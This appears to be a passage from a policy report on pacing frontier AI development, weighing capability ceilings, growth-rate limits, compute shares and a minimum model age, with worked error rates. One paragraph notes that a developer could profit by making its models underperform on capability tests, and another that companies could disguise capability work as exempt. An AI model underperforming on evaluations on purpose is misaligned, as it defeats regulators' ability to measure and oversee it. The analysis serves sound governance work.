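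Retesting an old model removes the effect of refits, new testing software and replaced benchmarks, as long as the model scores well enough on the new tests to give a useful result. Developers have to keep old models in working order, and someone has to pay to run them. An auditor would have to replace the oldest reference models every year or two, and each replacement adds a linking error. An outside evaluator should run the tests, because a developer under a rate limit benefits when its old model does well and its new one does badly.

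Some errors affect only the new model. If benchmark questions leaked after the developer trained the old model, only the new model would benefit, and retesting the old one would not reveal the leak. Better testing software is a harder problem because it can raise the two models' scores by different amounts. Anterola and colleagues expect newer models to make better use of extra computing when they answer. If a new testing program raises the new model's score by 5 points and the old one's by 2, measured growth rises by 3 points. The regulator then has to decide whether to credit those 3 points to the developer or to whoever wrote the program.

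### A ceiling and a rate limit together

A regulator could enforce both limits and stop any developer that breaks either one. This would catch a slow-growing developer that has passed the level limit as well as one that is still below it but growing too fast. The table shows how often a yearly check would give the wrong verdict, assuming no guard band, a σ of 2.75 and unrelated errors in the two readings.

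| The developer's true position | Ceiling alone | Rate limit alone | Either limit binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points inside both limits | 3% | 10% | 11% |
| 5 points over the ceiling, 5 inside the rate limit | 3% | 90% | 3% |
| 5 points inside the ceiling, 5 over the rate limit | 97% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 points over both limits | 3% | 10% | 2% |

A wrong verdict is a false alarm in the first row and a missed violation in the others. The pair misses far fewer violations when a developer has broken only one limit, but it raises more false alarms. A developer that always stayed 5 points inside both limits would have roughly a 30 percent chance of at least one false alarm in three years. Both calculations use the newest reading, so an unusually high one tends to trip both limits at once, and the pair provides little protection against a bad reading.

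If the regulator acted only when a developer appeared to break both limits, false alarms would fall to 2 percent. But it would fail to act 90 percent of the time when a developer had broken only the ceiling, and 97 percent of the time when a developer had broken only the rate limit.

When a ceiling on effective compute is combined with a limit on its growth, an error that loosens one matters less if the other still holds. If the regulator always underestimates algorithmic efficiency by a factor of five, the ceiling is five times too high, but a limit of fourfold growth per year makes developers take another 14 months to reach it. If efficiency grows faster than the regulator assumes, both limits loosen equally, so combining them doesn't help.

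Developers have to obey whichever limit is stricter, so an error that makes one limit too strict isn't offset by the other. If an overestimate of efficiency puts the ceiling below existing models, developers have to stop even though the rate limit would have let them continue. A regulator could reduce this risk by setting the ceiling high and relying on the rate limit until developers approach the ceiling.

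### Setting shares of compute

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 options for pacing American developers depend less on capability scores. One would require a company to use, for example, at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors with access similar to employees' would check how the company used its compute.

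Auditors could not easily tell safety research from capability research, because much of the work serves both purposes. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies may avoid using their best methods in research they have to publish, which could make the safety work less relevant. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a share of about 5 percent, small enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities.

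The government would raise or lower the shares according to measured capability, using something like the ECI. An error in the score would then change a developer's budget instead of deciding whether the developer has broken the law. Suppose the regulator cuts a developer's research compute by 10 percent for every point of growth above target, and a reading is 4 points too high. The developer loses 40 percent of its research compute for a quarter. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the developer's research would slow by about 23 percent. If its models would otherwise have improved by 4 points that quarter, the error would reduce their real growth by about 0.9 points. A developer could still gain by making its models underperform on the tests, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges.

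If a rule caps the share of compute that a company may use for capability research, the amount can still grow as the company's total compute grows. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months and a company normally uses half of it for capability research. Cutting that share to 5 percent is a tenfold reduction, but after 20 months the company would have as much research compute as before the cut. Algorithmic efficiency could also keep growing, and companies could generate training data in advance. The regulator would need the capability measurements to find out how much these gains had weakened the rule.

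The shares would also require a large change in how companies use their chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one leading company's accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to purposes other than paying customers. That company would have to multiply its customer share by more than two and a half to reach 70 percent. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes moving resources towards customers or safety only after automated AI research exceeds a threshold. Companies could put off the change until then, but someone would again have to measure whether a company had crossed the threshold.

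### Using only older models for AI research

Another of the AI Futures Project's options is the nine-month minimum age for models used in AI research. Auditors need to know only when training ended, because the age is counted from then. The project recommends choosing either this rule or the customer and safety shares. The rule adjusts automatically to the pace of progress. If a company's models improve by 15.5 points a year, the models it may use for research are about 12 points behind its newest. At 28.8 points a year, they are about 22 points behind.

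Auditors would still have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, and they could misclassify some. Exceptions for safety work or testing would also give companies room to disguise other work as exempt. The law would have to define when training finishes, because companies keep updating models after release. If an update did not restart the clock, a company could add new abilities to an old model. The rule also doesn't limit what people can achieve without AI, or how much compute they use.

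Because these rules measure less, they also can't respond when safety research goes badly, so the risk of catastrophe rises instead. Gan set each rule to use a year of the leader's advantage over its rivals and tried ten assumptions about safety research. The compute shares lowered the probability of catastrophe in every case, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The effect of the age rule ranged from a fall of 36 points to a rise of 12, because it adds most of its delay late, when keeping a model in use for another month is most dangerous.

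The AI Futures Project worked out its options in about a week and describes them as less thought-through than Plan A. It considers compute shares and model age imperfect substitutes for limiting risk itself, and would eventually prefer to have independent assessors cap each company's risk of existential catastrophe at, for example, 1 percent a month. But this cap would depend on the assessors' judgement, and the AI Futures Project warns that companies would press them for low estimates and a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked. It considers compute limits harder to abuse because they apply equally to all companies and corruption is easier to spot.
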